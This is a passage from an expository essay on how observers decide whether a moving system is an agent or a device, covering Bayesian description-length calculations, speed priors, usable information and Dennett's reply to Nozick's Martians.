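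Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Perceiving Animacy through Schematic Intuitive Physics*, found that the impression of animacy came back when physical forces could explain the deviations. They measured it both by asking people to describe freely what they saw and by asking them to search for a target on a screen. This fits the calculation well. The dog pulls, and the leash turns that pull into a crooked path. An observer who knows about the leash can treat the pull as the output and doesn't need to count each swerve as a mistake.

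People also form a view of what a system itself knows. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, modelled this as Bayesian inference over different kinds of mind. They showed people short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film, in which plain geometric shapes move about, and asked what was represented in the agent's mind. People needed only a few seconds to answer accurately. They were choosing among kinds of mind, such as one that represents more of its surroundings and one that represents less, so the experiment doesn't show how they would choose between a mind and a mechanism.

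### The builder and the watcher

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes imaginary toy cars. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If there is a lamp on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the car swings left. It speeds up as it gets closer and runs into the lamp. Someone who only watches might well say the car hates lamps. If the builder instead connects each sensor to the motor on its own side, the car turns away, and the watcher might say it fears them.

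Braitenberg uses such words himself, although he knows what every wire does. He argues that inventing a machine like this is much easier than working out its mechanism from its behaviour.

We can measure the builder's advantage in the grid world. Describing the wall-following triangle as a device took 20.09 nats because the observer had to learn the rule from the moves. Someone who had written the rule, and knew that the triangle was following it exactly, would have needed zero nats because they could predict every move with certainty.

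Prior knowledge only strengthens the verdict of "device" for wall-following, but it would reverse the verdict on the magenta path. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and a fixed sequence of moves is a device by definition. For an experimenter who knows the sequence, the device description takes 0 nats and the agent description takes 11.31, so the odds are about 82,000 to 1 for "device", compared with the spectator's 940 to 1 for "agent".

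The experimenter's knowledge improves the device description without making the agent description worse. "It is going to the magenta balloon" predicts the moves just as well as before, and "it hates lamps" still predicts where Braitenberg's car will go. So the builder has no reason to call the watcher's prediction bad. If the builder hands over the wiring diagram, the watcher's calculation will also classify the car as a device. As with Turing's remark about intelligence, it is then unclear whether the car ever had a goal.

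Most people looking at a moving object are closer to the watcher, but they have some device hypotheses. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman write in *Distinguishing between animates and inanimates* that adults see a moving object as inanimate when its path agrees with Newton's laws and as animate when it breaks them, but that paths are often ambiguous even for adults.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested how people see gadgets when they lack a good mechanical explanation, using 32 people and 30 gadgets. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that owners can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they press snooze. Others read that it does one or the other, with no mention of how to control which. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions,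 free will, consciousness and emotions. Waytz and colleagues told them to take the questions literally.

The average rating was 1.69 when gadgets were described as predictable and 2.02 when the same gadgets were described as unpredictable. The difference is statistically reliable, but both averages are close to "not at all". The difference doesn't seem to come from a belief that people are unpredictable, because when Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people, 24 said predictable movement was more typical of a human.

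The result only partly agrees with the 2018 calculation. Taking away a good device description should make "agent" more probable, and it did. But a clock that does one of two things at random is no easier to predict from a goal, and in the 2018 calculation neither description predicted the random walk well. Waytz and colleagues instead propose that people attribute minds partly because they want to understand and control what is around them. Consistent with this, people attributed more of a mind to a thing when they had an incentive to predict it accurately. Attributing a mind also made the thing *seem* more predictable to them, but that does not mean they predicted it better.

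They also describe two earlier studies that are closer to the contrast between builder and watcher. In one, by Barrett and Johnson, people who could not control some moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could. (The measure was a count of words, so the first group may just have talked more.) In the other, people with a strong desire for control rated two dogs as more humanlike than other people did. The formula includes the observer's knowledge but leaves out desires like this one.

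### When does more watching settle the matter?

Two observers who differ only in their priors on "agent" stay the same distance apart in nats, because each new move changes both their totals by the same amount. Their probabilities still converge, towards either one or zero, if the moves keep favouring the same class. After the magenta path, the sceptic who started at 5 per cent is at 98 per cent, and a believer who started at 95 per cent is above 99.99 per cent. After the random walk, the sceptic is at 0.4 per cent and the believer is at 62 per cent.

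Differences over particular rules also fade, provided that each observer gives the right rule some weight. If that weight is w, the device mixture's cumulative log loss never exceeds that of the right rule by more than ln(1/w) nats, however long the observer watches. An observer who gave the right rule one chance in a thousand therefore incurs at most 6.9 nats more loss than one who knew it from the start. This bound is the basis for Orseau and colleagues' claim that the bias of a subjective prior "quickly vanishes with evidence". The bound does not apply to an observer who gives the right rule no weight.

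This guarantee is about predictions, so two observers can agree on everything a system will do and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Suppose that a thermostat's best goal and best rule give the same probability to every output, and that every other hypothesis has dropped out. Ann and Bert both start with an even prior on the two classes. Ann gave that goal a weight of 1/4 among agents and that rule a weight of 1/1,000 among devices, so she settles at 250 to 1 for "agent". Bert reversed the two weights, so he settles at 250 to 1 for "device". Watching for another year will not change either observer's odds, because each new output multiplies the probability of both descriptions by the same number.

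This can happen whenever the device class contains an exact copy of the agent. A class that includes every computable rule contains a copy of every computable agent, so this is normal for very broad classes. The evidential reading of "observer-relative" doesn't resolve the disagreement, since Ann and Bert have no evidence left to pool. Either one of them is wrong in a way that no behaviour could reveal, or there is no fact for either to be wrong about.

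*What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of how quickly people let go of their expectations, but only about which goal an agent is pursuing. Orseau and colleagues cite this study, which ran four experiments with 30 people each, for the influence of prior knowledge. The viewers always knew that they were watching a human hand, so they never had to decide whether there was an agent.

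In the first experiment, a hand reached for an object, and viewers had to say whether the hand would lift, rotate or transport it. The clips stopped between 1.48 and 1.64 seconds after the hand began to move. Between these clips, viewers saw sets of longer ones that were easy to judge, in which one of the three actions came up 55 per cent of the time. All three actions were equally common in the short clips, so the expectation viewers had picked up from the longer clips was of no use to them.

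In the second experiment, the hand made three movements to build a shape, and the viewers had to work out the last one. The other two experiments showed two players who could each cooperate or not, and the viewers learned to expect the second player to do whatever the first had done. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the hand did what the viewers expected and when it did something else.

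| What the viewers inferred | Shortest clips: expected / unexpected | Longest of the short clips: expected / unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 57.2 / 38.3 | 95.5 / 91.3 |
| The goal of three actions | 65.0 / 40.8 | 98.7 / 93.3 |
| A player's choice, shown by one action | 64.9 / 41.6 | 95.5 / 86.6 |
| A player's choice, shown by a sequence | 64.1 / 36.1 | 97.2 / 80.2 |

For a single action, an extra 0.16 seconds of film reduced the effect of expectation from 19 percentage points to 4, which is too small to be statistically reliable. In the last experiment, a gap of 17 points remained. Viewers slightly preferred players who copy each other even before training, but that accounts for only about 4 of the 17 points.

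Chambon and colleagues attribute the difference to how abstract the intention is. A player can cooperate by rotating an object or by moving it, so the viewer cannot tell the strategy from the movement alone and has to rely more on what the player usually does. That resembles Ann and Bert's situation, where the evidence fits both answers. But the viewers only had to name the second player's movement, and the clips showed as much of it as in the first experiment. They seem to have kept relying on the player's reputation for longer than they needed to.

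## How does the cost of each description change the verdict?

A short description, such as the goal of winning at Go, can be hard to use for prediction. The cost of a description therefore has two parts, its length in bits and the number of computational steps needed to predict with it. The grid-world scores that Orseau and colleagues report leave out the second part, since they don't count the computation needed to work out the agent's best moves. This hardly matters on a small grid, but with harder goals it can reverse the verdict.

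### A chess player in the Game of Life

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes a case where the two descriptions differ greatly in cost. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it carefully can predict every later state with certainty.

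Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then recover its own shape. In principle, one could build a universal computer from such parts and have it play chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across.

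Suppose such a pattern is playing chess against itself and we want to know White's next move. We could apply the rule to every cell, which Dennett describes as following "a few trillion pixels through a few hundred thousand generations". This takes on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> updates. Or we could work out White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that represents it.

Treating the Life pattern as a chess player gives faster predictions, but the method takes longer to state. Anyone who can see the pattern needs only the Life rule to predict it, and the rule fits in a few short sentences. Predicting it as a chess player requires the rules of chess and a key that shows which arrangements of cells stand for which pieces and moves. For the Go network, the agent description was shorter because it stated only the goal, while the device description, a long list of weights, gave the next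 move quickly. So the agent description is not always shorter or always faster.

The fast method can also go wrong, because the chess program may not find the best move, or stray debris may drift into the machine and break it. Dennett thinks such risks are often worth taking. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he errs only about 5 per cent of the time, but he has to work much harder on each prediction. Both make money, and neither can call the other's pattern an illusion. Jones may make more because he can place more bets.

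Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real depends only on the length of a description, not on the time it takes to use it. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Several patterns can pass this test at once, so Jones and Brown can't use it to choose which one to bet on.

### What if only length counts?

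Suppose an observer ignores computing time, includes every possible device program, and gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, as before. This is a version of a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The *reference machine* is the programming language or computer in which the observer measures the programs' lengths.

Take any agent description, with a goal that takes ℓ(u) bits to state. A programmer can write a planner, put the goal after it, and let the program output whatever the planner finds best at each step. The result is a device in the full sense. If the planner and its model of the surroundings take *a* bits, the same *a* bits will do for every goal, so the shortest device description of a behaviour can't be much longer than its shortest agent description:

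$$\ell_{\text{device}}\le \ell_{\text{agent}}+a$$

Orseau and colleagues make this half of the argument when they write that the prior over devices contains an "interpreter" for all agents, whose cost limits how much more it can take to describe an agent as a device than as an agent. The inequality requires a planner that a computer can run. It doesn't cover AIXI, a theoretical agent they also mention, because AIXI learns about its surroundings by Solomonoff's method, which no program can carry out exactly.

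A real program comes close to this construction. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of the game and the learning procedure are both simple to describe, although the trained network needs megabytes of weights. The rules, the learning procedure and the random seed are therefore enough to describe the network as a device, and they amount to little more than a goal and a planner. If only length counts, this description is much better than a list of the weights, but using it means repeating thousands of hours of training on specialised chips.

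There is also an argument in the other direction. The 2018 paper only supposes its conclusion, in the phrase "if any device can be represented as an agent", but the derivation is short. Take a deterministic device d and define a utility function that copies it:

$$u_d(\text{history})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the latest output is the one } d \text{ would give}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

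An agent with this goal earns 1 at once if it gives the same output as d, and it can go on earning 1 at every later step. With discount factor γ, that is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. Any other output earns 0 now and at most 1 at each later step, which is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference is exactly 1, so the best output is always the one d gives, whatever the surroundings are like. An agent that never errs will therefore behave exactly like d. The code for u<sub>d</sub> is the code for d with a comparison added, and if the comparison takes *b* bits, then

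$$\ell_{\text{agent}}\le \ell_{\text{device}}+b$$

So the two lengths differ by at most a constant, the larger of *a* and *b*. The second inequality holds only for deterministic devices. If a device picks among three outputs with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, no ε-greedy agent matches it exactly, because such an agent would give the two less likely outputs equal probability.

u<sub>d</sub> is the goal of doing whatever d does. An example is the stone's goal of falling along a parabola. The 2018 definition accepts any utility function as a goal, though many people would say that u<sub>d</sub> isn't really one. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to say what makes a function a proper goal. Excluding it would not affect the first inequality, because a device program can contain a planner whatever we decide to call a goal.

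### Does a large constant rescue the verdict?

The first inequality puts a ceiling on the odds. Every agent has a copy among the devices with at least 2<sup>−a</sup> times its weight, so

$$M_d(y\mid x)\ge 2^{-a}M_g(y\mid x)$$

and the odds for "agent" can never exceed 2<sup>a</sup> to 1, however long the observer watches. (For deterministic devices there is a similar ceiling of 2<sup>b</sup> to 1 on the odds for "device", if the agent class gives full weight to agents that never err.) The grid world had no such ceiling because none of its device rules could plan.

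One can reply that 2<sup>a</sup> is usually enormous. Even a compact route-finding program takes several hundred bits in most languages, and 300 bits would allow odds of about 10<sup>90</sup> to 1. The strongest verdict for "agent" in the grid world, about 700 trillion to 1, needed a lead of only 49 bits. A large constant still allows decisive verdicts, so the two inequalities do not show that the distinction between agent and device is empty.

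The reply is less successful against the worry that the verdict depends on the reference machine. When we measure the shortest program for a string of data, changing the machine changes the answer by at most a constant, which matters less as the data get longer, as Finzi and colleagues explain in their review of the theory. Here, however, the lead can't grow beyond *a* bits, and *a* also depends on the machine, so more data won't make the choice of machine negligible. Two observers may see exactly the same behaviour but use different machines. If one machine has planning and the map built in, so that calling on them takes 3 bits, the odds for "agent" can never exceed 8 to 1. If the other needs 300 bits for the same job, the odds may be astronomically high.

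The agent class in the 2018 calculation has planning built in, because the length of an agent description counts only its goal. A machine with planning built in is therefore not clearly rigged in favour of devices. If the observer added *a* bits for the planner to each agent description, M<sub>g</sub> could never exceed M<sub>d</sub>, and "agent" would never win at even priors. One can defend leaving out the planner by saying that acting to further a goal is simply what "agent" means. Even so, on length alone, a strong verdict of "agent" requires an observer for whom planning adds few bits to an agent description but many to a device description.

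### Charging for time

The argument so far lets a device program plan for as long as it likes at no cost. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected to this feature of Solomonoff's method in general, because it gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps has the weight

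$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}=2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)}$$

Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight in the prior as much as adding one bit to its length. Data that no program can produce within t steps get at most 1/t of the prior probability in total. Filan and colleagues prove that an observer using this prior still learns well. If a program can generate a deterministic sequence in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, the observer makes only a logarithmic number of errors. However, the prior is impractical to calculate exactly.

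Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for the devices, which penalizes a device with a planner inside it for all the computation its planning takes. But they point out that this creates a new problem. The agent description finds the best action using the formula for V given earlier, a form of the Bellman equation, and is not penalized for this calculation. If any device can be represented as an agent, everything may then end up looking like an agent.

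The copying goal u<sub>d</sub> shows how this would happen. Describing d as a device takes ℓ<sub>d</sub> + log<sub>2</sub> t bits. Describing it as an agent with the goal u<sub>d</sub> takes ℓ<sub>d</sub> + b bits, with nothing added for time. The agent description therefore takes fewer bits once t exceeds 2<sup>b</sup>. Since t covers all the computing up to the latest output, it keeps rising as the observer watches. If b is 20, even a wall-follower counts as an agent after about a million steps of computation.

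To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose to "take away something from agents", for example by doubling the goal's length, so that its weight is 2<sup>−2ℓ(u)</sup> instead of 2<sup>−ℓ(u)</sup>. The copy then takes 2ℓ<sub>d</sub> + 2b bits to describe, so it beats the device only if log<sub>2</sub> t exceeds ℓ<sub>d</sub> + 2b. For a 60-bit device with b = 20, that would take more than 2<sup>100</sup> steps, too many for any observer to see.

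Doubling the length of a goal's description works against most copies, but it penalises goals that are long to state rather than goals that are hard to plan for. "Reach the lamp" and "give checkmate" might take about equally many bits to state in a language that has words for both, so they get about the same penalty, even though planning for the first is trivial and planning for the second is very hard. A long but easy goal gets a larger penalty than a short but hard one.

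The correction also depends on which speed prior the observer uses, and the 2018 paper cites both without choosing between them. Schmidhuber runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2<sup>i−ℓ</sup> steps, so longer programs start in later phases, which carry less weight. He also weights each program's output by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so length counts twice. Filan and colleagues show that the resulting weight is 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>/t, up to a constant factor. This prior already counts a device's length twice, so doubling the goal only treats agents the same way. The penalty is 2ℓ<sub>d</sub> + 2b for a copy and 2ℓ<sub>d</sub> + log<sub>2</sub> t for the device, so the copy has the lower penalty after about 2<sup>2b</sup> steps, however long the device is. With b = 20, that is about a trillion steps, or less than twenty minutes at a billion steps per second.

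A simpler remedy is to penalize both descriptions for running time. Checking an output against d requires running d, so the copying goal takes at least as long as the device and is b bits longer. A device with a planner inside takes about as long as the agent it imitates and is up to *a* bits longer. Neither copy can then score better than its original, but the odds for "agent" are again capped at about 2<sup>a</sup>, because both descriptions are now penalized for planning time.

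### Three observers and a puzzle

Suppose a machine moves the pieces of a small puzzle, and two descriptions have each predicted every move so far with certainty. The agent description is that the machine wants to solve the puzzle in the fewest moves. This takes 20 bits to state, but working out the moves takes 2<sup>50</sup> steps. The device description is a fixed rule that takes 60 bits to state and only 2<sup>5</sup> steps to apply. Each observer scores a description by its length in bits, and an observer who counts time adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. The description with the lower score is favored, and each bit of difference doubles the odds.

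| Observer | Agent (bits) | Device (bits) | Verdict at even priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts length only | 20 | 60 | Agent, about a trillion to 1 |
| Charges for time | 20 + 50 = 70 | 60 + 5 = 65 | Device, 32 to 1 |
| Charges for time and plans in 2<sup>30</sup> steps | 20 + 30 = 50 | 60 + 5 = 65 | Agent, about 33,000 to 1 |

The last two observers use the same scoring rule and have seen the same moves, so they disagree only because one is better at puzzles. At a billion steps per second, the slower planner takes 13 days to make a prediction that the faster one makes in about a second. Anyone who can plan in fewer than 2<sup>45</sup> steps will favour "agent".

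These verdicts also depend on how heavily the observer penalizes time. The standard penalty of one bit per doubling of time is a convention, and an impatient observer might use a larger one. The verdict on the slower planner changes from "device" to "agent" if the penalty falls below 8/9 of a bit per doubling, which is close to the standard. The verdict on the faster planner changes to "device" if the penalty rises above 1.6 bits.

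It is also unclear whether the faster planner's skill should count toward the length of the agent description. Suppose this observer knows some shortcuts that narrow the search. If we treat the shortcuts as part of the observer, the agent description is 50 bits long. If we write them into the description, they add to its length, and the verdict changes to "device" once they take more than 15 bits. This is the question of the reference machine again, because an observer's skill is like an instruction that is built into one machine but has to be spelled out for another.

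The meaning of odds of 32 to 1 for "device" depends on whose time t measures. If t is the time the *system* would need, the odds can be evidence about how it works. Suppose the puzzle machine answers within a second and runs at a billion steps per second. It can't be doing a search of 2<sup>50</sup> steps, so it must be using a faster method of planning or a rule. If t is the time the *observer* needs, a long search is a reason to use the rule, but it isn't evidence that the machine lacks a goal. The 2018 paper refers to how efficiently observers can apply each stance, so its t is the observer's time. A score that includes this time measures how useful a description is to someone, even when we convert the score into a probability, so 32 to 1 shouldn't be read as the odds that an engineer who opened the machine would find no planner.

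### Information that an observer can use

Instead of adding time to length, one can limit the predictions an observer is able to make and ask how well the observer does within that limit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this with a set V of the prediction methods available to the observer. Let Y be what the observer wants to predict and X some further information. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best method in V:

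$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to y after the observer learns x, and "inf" means the lowest value that methods in V can reach or approach. The *usable information* in X about Y is the amount by which X reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as the standard measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a limited observer, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, since unlimited computing could recover the text. A reader with ordinary abilities can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

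Planning can make the information in a system's goal usable, much as decryption does for an encrypted message. Suppose that a system chooses among four moves, all equally common overall, and that the goal and the current position together determine which one it makes. Without knowing the goal and the position, every observer faces 2 bits of uncertainty per move. An observer who can plan gains all 2 bits from learning them. An observer gains 0 bits if nothing in V helps find the best move, although the Shannon information is still 2 bits.

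A later paper, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), calls usable information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information" and also measures it for single cases. The value for a single case can be negative, which means the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the extra information. This could happen to a weak chess player who knows that a machine's goal is to win and confidently expects the wrong move. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the amount of usable information depends on the prediction method's biases as well as its power.

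Finzi and colleagues point out that usable information leaves out the effort of finding a good method, because V limits only the time it takes to use one. This matters for devices, because a wall-following rule is easy to apply once we have it, but someone who only watches has to discover it first. They set a single time limit T for both finding and using a method. Among the programs that run within this limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss on the data. They call this program's length *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can extract, and count the remaining loss as randomness for that observer.

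Finzi and colleagues also use the Game of Life as an example. An observer with enough time can apply the rule over and over, but one with less time has to learn the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. The researchers haven't proved that Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they found it in a simpler system called rule 54, a row of cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the row many steps later, some directly and others by working through the rows in between.

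With little computing power, the direct networks did better. As computing power increased, the estimated length of their program grew, apparently because they were learning about more kinds of moving shape. Above a certain level, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best program dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule itself. They consider such a drop unusual and expect that, with most natural data, more computing power will reveal more structure.

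The shapes in rule 54 aren't agents, so the experiment doesn't test the choice between agent and device. But it supports part of what Dennett claims about his chess machine. An observer without enough computing power to follow every cell may do best with a longer description that refers to larger things, and those things can drop out of the best description when the observer gets more computing power.

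### Do people choose the cheaper explanation?

People sometimes explain each other's actions by habit instead of by a plan. A habit is close to a device description, since it links a situation directly to an action. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the tradeoff for the person who acts. Planning takes a lot of computation, because the person has to search through possible outcomes, but it adapts quickly to new circumstances. A habit is a stored response that takes little computation to use but is slow to change.

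An experiment by Adams illustrates the difference between acting from a goal and acting from habit. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, as expected if they were pressing to get food they wanted, but rats with extensive training continued. Before the food changed, either a goal or a habit would have predicted the lever presses equally well.

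Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers take habits into account. They showed 264 people a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route between work and home. Then a shortcut opened. After seeing two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take it. After eight trips, 86 per cent did. The participants then learned that the person had kept to the old route and had to explain why. Habits came up in 43 per cent of the explanations after two trips and 57 per cent after eight.

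In a second experiment, 51 people read that a commuter named Bob might form a habit of taking his usual route, and they estimated how likely he was to ignore a new shortcut. Their average estimate was below 50 per cent even after 20 days, and it levelled off at around 50 per cent for longer periods. Observers seem to expect too much planning. In virtual-maze studies cited by Gershman and colleagues, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

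Most observers assumed a plan rather than a habit, even though "He'll go the way he always goes" is about as easy as a prediction can be. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people simply pick the explanation that takes the least work. Anyone can see at a glance which of two routes on a small map is shorter, so assuming a habit would have saved the observers almost no work.

Further experiments used written stories to vary how quickly a character made a decision and how much else the character had to think about. Gershman and colleagues expected observers to predict more habitual behaviour from someone who was hurried or distracted. Observers who reason this way use the time a person had to think as evidence of whether that person planned. To test the effect of the observer's own effort, one could give observers a second task while they watch and see whether they mention goals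 less often.

People can also predict each other from social roles, without working out what anyone wants. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that alongside the ability to reason about minds, people have a second intuitive theory that interprets social life through roles and the rules attached to them. A customer expects a cashier to ask for payment and doesn't need to think about the cashier's desires. Reasoning from roles may well take less effort, but it is often also more accurate, so people's use of roles doesn't show that they are trying to save effort. A customer who predicts a cashier's behavior from a rule also doesn't conclude that the cashier is a device.

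## Does agency vanish for an observer who can predict everything?

Suppose an observer knew the position of every particle and could work out, without effort, what all of them would do next. Attributing goals to things would never help this observer predict anything. If agency depends on which description is most useful to the observer, then nothing would be an agent for this observer, not even a person. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as an objection to Dennett, who answered it in *True Believers*.

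### The Martians and the stock market

Nozick's observers are Martians so intelligent that people are to them what simple thermostats are to clever engineers. As Dennett tells it, where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see only vast numbers of particles. They can still predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the paper tape as the closing Dow Jones average. Nozick asked whether people would be *believers* from the Martians' point of view. Dennett's believers are systems that we can predict by assuming that they act rationally on beliefs and desires, so we can put the argument in terms of agents:

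1. A system is an agent if the intentional stance is the best way to predict it.
2. The Martians have a better way to predict people, because they can compute everything from physics.
3. So people are not agents for the Martians.
4. People are agents for one another, because they have no better way.
5. So whether someone is an agent depends on who is looking.

Step 1 resembles some of Dennett's earlier remarks. He refuses to count a lectern as an agent because assuming that it wants to stay put gives us no new predictions. By the same test, assuming that a broker wants to sell gives the Martians no new predictions either. Dennett admits that his earlier writing sometimes invited this relativist reading, but he rejects it.

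The 2018 calculation supports the objection. The Martians are in the position of the experimenter who knows the triangle's moves in advance. For the 66-step walk to the blue balloon, their device description takes 0 nats and the agent description takes 72.04, so they would favour "device" by about 10<sup>31</sup> to 1. At even priors they could not favour "agent" for any system, because their device description already gives the system's behaviour a probability of 1, and no other description can give it a higher one.

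### Would the stance work if they tried it?

Dennett first replies that it doesn't matter whether the Martians need the intentional stance. Anyone can choose whether to adopt it, but how well it would work for them is an objective fact. If the Martians used it to predict a broker's behavior, it would work as well for them as it does for us.

On the walk to the blue balloon, guessing among four moves 66 times takes 91.5 nats and the agent description takes 72.0, a saving of 19.5 nats. The Martians would get the same saving if they used the same list of goals and the same model of errors. Their physics gives them an alternative that takes far fewer nats, but it doesn't make the agent description any worse. Similarly, Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. If the remaining moves are equally likely, that saves any observer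 who uses the stance about 3.3 bits per move.

So step 1 is false if a system counts as an agent whenever the stance would predict it well, even if the stance does no better than the observer's other methods. But this definition also removes Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern. It would make a stone an agent too, because assuming that the stone wants to fall along a parabola predicts its path far better than guessing does. We excluded the stone only because Newton's mechanics predicts the path just as well and more simply. If we instead require the stance to add something to what the observer can already predict, agency again vanishes for the Martians, who can predict everything without it.

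### What would the Martians miss?

Dennett next replies that the Martians' picture of the world would be incomplete. When a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or if someone else had placed the order. Dennett thinks Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. He compares them to someone who has studied an engine without realising that many different devices would work as its spark plugs.

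It isn't obvious that Nozick's Martians would miss this. They can compute what would have happened if the broker had used another finger as easily as they compute what did happen. By running many such cases, they could collect all the movements that have nearly the same effect on the market, and would then have the concept of a share order under another name. They would have no practical use for the concept, but Dennett only needs the pattern to be there for them to find.

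It is less clear that they would have found *agency*. Spark plugs and thermostats also come in many physical versions. If different movements can do the same job, there is a pattern above the level of particles, but that pattern need not involve beliefs and desires. Dennett therefore needs his further claim that at some points in social life, what people do depends on what they believe or want, and not on any other similarities or differences between them.

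He supports it with a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same but has to calculate, among many other things, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

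A listener in Oxford objected that the Martian could also predict the Earthling's prediction, since the Earthling is made of particles too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car.

However, predictions about things that aren't agents can cause the same bafflement. Anyone can tell that a marble released at the rim of a kitchen bowl will end up at the bottom. A Martian who only ever calculated one instant after another would find that prediction just as baffling, though nobody thinks the marble wants to be there. Physics offers a shortcut for the marble, because friction removes energy until the marble can only rest at the lowest point. The driver is harder to account for in this way. If a road is closed, he will take another, and if the first shop has no wine, he will try a second or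 borrow a bottle from a neighbour. These movements have the same outcome, but they don't seem to share a physical mechanism that explains why.

### Why group these movements together?

Jonathan Bennett makes this the test of whether we may use words like "want" at all. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its goals when chemical explanations are wider, deeper and potentially more exact. We often have to because we don't know the chemistry, but Martians who knew it would not have that reason. Bennett answers with the food-seeking animal, whose goal connects behaviours that physiology treats separately. He thinks intentional concepts are legitimate only when they make such a connection, and he calls this the *unity condition*.

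Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. As with the thermostat, we don't need to mention a goal to explain this behavior. By contrast, the best single description of the situations in which the food-seeking animal acts is that in each it can do something that will bring it food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations similar to these, given what the animal can perceive.

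The Martians could list all these episodes in physical terms, but however much computing power they had, only getting food would unite the list. Grouping the episodes this way also supports new predictions. If the animal can now get food only by digging, we expect it to dig, although we have never seen it do so. Bennett points out that this expectation is justified only if it is no accident that the animal has so many ways of getting food. He suggests that either evolution kept those mechanisms because they brought in food or the animal has learned which movements do so. Martians who predicted each movement separately would make no errors, but they would have no explanation of why the movements go together.

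This improves on Dennett's share order because it excludes the stone and the thermostat without depending on what the observer already knew. It is also stricter than the 2018 calculation, which gave odds of 940 to 1 for "agent" after one trip to the magenta balloon. Bennett would presumably want to see the triangle reach the balloon from several directions and around different obstacles.

The unity condition leaves some room for choice. Bennett accepts that meeting it is a matter of degree, though he thinks some things clearly fail. Whether a set of movements has a single physical description also depends on which words count as physical, since anyone could coin one word for everything the animal does to get food. But this choice of vocabulary doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. Bennett advises Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound "less of a realist and more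 of a libertine" than he is.

### Could the Martians do without the stance altogether?

Dennett's remaining reply starts from a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats him as someone who wants to win. If the Earthling passes for a Martian instead, the Martian is still treating a supposed fellow Martian as an agent. Dennett thinks this is unavoidable because beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate have to regard themselves as intentional systems, and anyone who intends to learn what other beings know has to regard those beings the same way.

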